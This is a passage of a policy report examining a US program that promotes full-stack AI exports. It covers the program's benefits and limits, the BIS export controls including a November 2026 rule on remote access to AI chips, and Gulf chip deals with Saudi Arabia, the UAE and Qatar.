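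ITA's past reporting gives some reason to be wary of how it will present the program's successes. In 2023, Commerce's inspector general found that ITA had picked its most compelling stories about removing foreign trade barriers for Congress and the public, which gave an impression of success in cases it had not fully resolved. An honest account of the program would at least specify the package, the buyer, the contract's value and the help officials gave.

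### Would the companies have made these sales anyway?

In June 2026, five months before the first designations, Winter-Levy and Tawil warned that the program might endorse deals that companies would make without it. If the Indonesian hospitals were going to buy the American system anyway, the sale would look like a success for the program even though a commercial officer's work on it added nothing and a federal loan moved risk from private lenders to taxpayers.

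The design of the first round makes this more likely. Companies had three months to assemble a package covering five layers, and the anchor member had to have sold abroad before. Large companies with foreign customers could meet these requirements most easily, and they need an introduction least.

The International Trade Administration prefers markets where a rival from a country of concern is competing. If officials kept to that preference, they would spend their time on sales whose outcome is uncertain, and even a very large company might need help against a competitor backed by a foreign government. The Climate Leadership Council (2025), a policy group, likewise argued in a guide to federal export agencies that growing state-backed competition calls for more commercial diplomacy.

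The three packages only partly support this answer. Nvidia's is the strongest case because the Chinese company Huawei also sells AI chips and the systems around them. A government choosing between the two may care about financing and diplomatic ties as much as speed. But foreign buyers have wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get, often because of limited supply or American export controls, and an embassy's recommendation does not increase the supply.

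OpenAI faces a different kind of competition from Chinese developers, who release capable models that anyone can download and run. These models attract governments that do not want to depend on a foreign supplier. American officials can vouch for OpenAI's reliability, and a loan might make its service cheaper, but OpenAI would still run the system. The help may therefore have the least effect on the buyers most tempted by the Chinese models.

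Salesforce fits the preference worst. The company told Stan that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, and its best-known competitors in business software are American and European. Its record suggests that it can find foreign government customers on its own, though it might lose some ministries to a Chinese supplier without U.S. government help. The packages involving HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, raise the same doubt, since HUMAIN had announced deals with Nvidia and AMD two months before Trump signed the order.

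This doesn't prove that Commerce ignored its own preference. A pre-set consortium doesn't need a buyer, so officials often had no particular sale to judge when they designated these packages. They could consider which markets a company named and who its competitors were, but not whether a given ministry was undecided. Winter-Levy and Tawil are right that designation does little to identify which sales need help, though designation alone also takes little government time or money. The government commits more later, when an officer spends weeks on a deal or an agency lends money.

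There is some protection at that stage, because the Export-Import Bank is supposed by law to supplement private lenders, not compete with them, and the Development Finance Corporation works under a similar principle. Both therefore have reason to ask whether a project could find money elsewhere. For advocacy and license priority, the only equivalent test is the officials' own view of American interests. The Foreign Commercial Service has about 200 people, so Commerce will have to choose which deals to support. It could start by asking each consortium who else is bidding.

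A House bill would require Commerce to estimate the success of American full-stack exports in an "AI export success tracker", according to Congress Docket's unofficial summary, *To facilitate the export of United States artificial intelligence systems*. The first estimate would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law, with regular estimates for five years afterward. Total exports would not be enough to address Winter-Levy and Tawil's point, because they would include sales the companies could have made alone. To address it, Commerce would also need to record which buyers had a serious offer from a rival in a country of concern, and what American officials did before the buyer chose.

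## How the program fits with export controls and the Gulf chip deals

Two parts of the Commerce Department handle AI exports, and their jobs can conflict. ITA promotes the packages, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export controls and decides whether advanced chips may be exported to a particular buyer. On 16 November 2026, the day Commerce announced the first 33 designations, BIS filed a rule that made AI chips harder to sell in five countries, including Indonesia. An American officer could now recommend the server manufacturer in the earlier example to the Indonesian hospitals, but the manufacturer would still need BIS's permission to ship the chips.

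### What license priority can change

In the April call, the International Trade Administration offered designated groups "prioritized review processes for linked license applications", meaning applications tied to a particular sale. BIS can start reviewing these applications sooner and discuss problems with the company earlier, but it applies the same legal standard and can still refuse them. As with the other benefits, officials decide whether to give priority at all, though the American AI Exports Program website offers "prioritized processing" without stating this condition.

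BIS normally consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy on chip licenses. Commerce consults the same three departments on designations, so license reviewers may already know the companies. Applicants also had to identify products and destinations likely to raise export control questions, which could save time during license review.

However, a pre-set consortium does not need a buyer when it applies, and ITA accepted preliminary information from groups that did not yet know their end users. The end user often matters most in a chip license decision. Officials want to know who will own the servers, who will rent them, and whether either has ties to China. They can hardly begin checking this before there is a sale.

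Under the export regulations, the departments should normally settle an application or send it to the president within 90 days, though time spent waiting for information may not count toward the limit. A quicker answer could save a sale if a Chinese rival is ready to deliver, but priority helps less if most applications in the queue have it. AMD and Nvidia both lead designated packages, so longer waits may fall mainly on smaller exporters outside the program.

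### The AI diffusion rule and what replaced it

BIS published the AI diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Joe Biden left office. It would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country. Buyers in 18 close allies could have imported chips with few limits, while most exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have remained blocked.

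Most other countries, including the Gulf states and Malaysia, would have been limited by default to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. Small orders would not have counted toward the limit, and companies that met American security standards could have obtained larger allocations. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in the interim final rule published on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments.

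When Trump signed Executive Order 14320 in July 2025, chip exports depended mainly on older controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security had restricted sales to China in October 2022. In October 2023 it tightened those controls and extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, but not Malaysia or Indonesia. An American company therefore needed a license to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia but, in practice, usually not to Malaysia.

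This left companies with some legal uncertainty. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS had promised to replace the diffusion rule but had not settled what the new rule would contain. Companies also did not know whether the parts of the diffusion rule that repeated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

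The rescission removed the control on model weights, so a consortium that wants to install a closed model in a foreign data center no longer has to account for it. BIS kept its worldwide authority over certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so shipping American-designed chips directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia does not avoid US controls.

### The November 2026 rule

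Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent access to them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

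The new rule limits this kind of access. An exporter now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. BIS decides on these applications case by case.

The rule covers any data center with enough Chinese customers, even one in Malaysia or France, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

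BIS measures the amount in "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The limit is 12 million. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the limit, as would a smaller number of newer chips. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers connected to share work count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work between two linked sites.

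The restriction also applies if the operator takes on the Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already supplying more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it does not consider them the same security threat.

The program excludes companies from six "countries of concern", while the arms embargo list used here has more than 20 countries. The program's ownership rules would not bar a Libyan company from a consortium, for example, but a data center that sold that company enough computing would need a license for its chips.

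The other main change is a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion (chips reaching a forbidden user). Companies with a U.S. headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also gave chip factories fewer ways to show that designs from certain foreign customers fall outside the controls, but this should matter little to packages built around American-designed chips.

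Some companies may have to review past sales as well as new ones. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier data center projects with remote customers from China and other embargoed countries.

It is also unclear how closely Commerce coordinated the rule with the program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. The officials who process license applications from designated groups are therefore applying a rule that other parts of the government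 wrote.

### One package and two buyers in Malaysia

Suppose a designated consortium has a package with 2,000 chips, each with the same score as an H100. The two possible buyers are a Malaysian company that wants to own its data center and an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia. The figures are invented, except for the chip score and the limit.

| Buyer and use | Does the exporter need a license? | What can license priority do? |
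|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, with only Malaysian customers | Yes, because the buyer is in one of the five countries | Speed up the review |
| US cloud company, with only Malaysian customers | No, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements | Nothing |
| US cloud company, which will rent 500 of the chips to a Chinese company | No, because 500 chips score 7.9 million | Nothing |
| US cloud company, which will rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company | Yes, because 1,000 chips score 15.8 million | Speed up the review |

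The US cloud company's exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries, so it does not apply in the last case. If the company rented the Chinese customer 500 chips in Malaysia and 400 in a linked data center in Singapore, the total would be 14.2 million, and the exporter would again need a license.

Designation may help the Malaysian company because its supplier has to wait for a BIS license, while the American cloud company can often receive the same chips without one. A Malaysian ministry in a hurry therefore has a reason to rent from an American operator, even if it would prefer a locally controlled data center. In these five countries, the rule makes packages run by American companies easier to sell than packages that transfer the hardware to a local owner.

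### The Gulf deals in order

In its November rule, BIS restored the license requirement that its 2023 controls had set for a group of countries including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar. The exemption for American companies in the five new countries does not extend to the Gulf, so an American cloud company needs a license to install advanced chips in its own data center in Qatar.

The current series of deals began during Trump's trip to the Gulf in May 2025. On 13 May, Nvidia announced that HUMAIN, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, would buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000. AMD announced a plan with HUMAIN for 500 megawatts of computing capacity, costing up to $10 billion. Both were commercial plans, and the companies still needed export licenses.

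Two days later, the Commerce Department announced an American-Emirati plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would help operate it. The announcement did not give G42 a license for the chips either.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership on 18 November 2025. The next day, Commerce said it had authorized the Gulf companies G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Microsoft had disclosed earlier that month that it received licenses in September to send more advanced chips to its own data centers in the UAE.

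By the end of August 2026, HUMAIN was using AMD chips to serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that AMD, HUMAIN and the network equipment maker Cisco planned to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. Their joint venture aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

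On 23 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the agreement with Qatar. Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. Commerce did not specify the chip model, so it is unclear exactly how much computing power Qatar will get.

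### Did any of these deals run through the program?

None of the 2025 deals could have resulted from designation under the program. The May agreements came before Trump signed the order, and Commerce approved the chips for G42 and HUMAIN in November 2025, more than four months before it opened the call for proposals. Commerce did not designate any packages until a year after those approvals.

There is no evidence that the program produced the Qatar agreement. The timing does not rule this out, since Commerce announced the agreement a week after the program's first designations. But Commerce did not mention the program or name a consortium in the announcement, and it linked the agreement to the economic partnership that Trump and Qatar had agreed to in May 2025.

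Qatar also obtained Commerce's agreement to authorize a stated number of chips for QAI and American operators, whereas designation gives a consortium at most earlier review. A country that wants a very large number of chips therefore has good reason to negotiate directly with Commerce before considering the program's packages.

The program and the Gulf chip deals could still overlap later. QAI has permission to receive chips but may need cooling, security software or applications, which it could buy from a designated consortium. An American cloud company could also belong to a consortium and be one of the operators in Qatar.

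### HUMAIN and the AMD packages

Some companies are already involved in both the program and the Gulf deals. Three of AMD's designated packages reportedly involve HUMAIN, but HUMAIN's role and the packages' target markets remain unconfirmed.

Under the program's rules, HUMAIN's role in a package would affect which countries the package could target. If HUMAIN supplied most of the hardware layer by value, for instance by selling computing from its own data centers, it would need the exception for National Champion Enterprises, and the package could cover only Saudi Arabia. If AMD's chips made up the largest share instead, HUMAIN could join as an ordinary foreign member, and the package could target other countries too.

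HUMAIN already serves customers outside Saudi Arabia, which suggests that it may want the wider market. It could, for example, sell computing from Riyadh to a company in Egypt. The Egyptian company would then use American chips and perhaps American models, but HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company, would control the service and keep part of the revenue. This would serve the executive order's aims less well than a sale by an American operator, but better than losing the customer to Huawei.

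The November rule also applies to HUMAIN. If HUMAIN sold Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing, it would need a license for the chips involved, whether or not it belonged to a designated consortium.

### Do the exports make the United States safer?

Supporters argue that a country that builds its AI systems on American technology will probably stay with it. Engineers learn the software for Nvidia or AMD chips, companies write programs for those chips, and switching becomes expensive. The United States also gains influence because the country will want licenses for the next generation of chips. BIS made part of this argument when it announced the November rule, saying the government wanted to promote American technology abroad for legitimate commercial uses while protecting sensitive technology.

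A customer can depend on American chips without depending on American AI. The program excludes Chinese models from its packages, but a buyer that owns its servers can download a model from DeepSeek and run it on them. Chips already delivered will also keep working if Washington refuses the next license. The argument that exports make customers dependent on the United States is more convincing for services that an American company runs, because the company can withdraw access.

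Critics worry first about diversion, which can happen even when there is a signed contract and a foreign delivery address. Johnson cited reports that Alice Huang of the Chinese company Megaspeed helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. American policymakers are scrutinizing Huang.

Supporters can reply that a large government-backed data center is easier to watch than a series of sales through brokers. Inspectors know where the building is and can count the servers. Commerce said the Qatar agreement includes requirements on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and that BIS will monitor compliance. This kind of oversight is a good safeguard against someone removing thousands of chips.

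It works less well against remote use. The limit for Chinese and other embargoed customers is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or a quarter of one percent of 300,000 chips. An inspector who counts every server could easily miss a Chinese customer using that many through a company registered elsewhere. BIS would need reliable records of who owns each customer and how much computing it uses, and staff to check them.

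Critics also object that the exports move computing power out of the United States. The American government has less control over the electricity supply and physical security of chips installed in Qatar. Putting 200,000 of the chips in American-run data centers would let the United States keep some control over how operators use them, even though the data centers would be in Qatar.

Chip exports to the Gulf delay projects in the United States if American companies have enough power and buildings but too few chips. If the companies have chips they can't yet power, installing some in the Gulf puts them to use sooner. Nvidia alone sells millions of AI chips a year, so 300,000 spread over roughly two years would probably not change the overall balance of supply and demand much. Several agreements of that size could, and Commerce would have to consider them together, along with the packages it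 promotes through the program.
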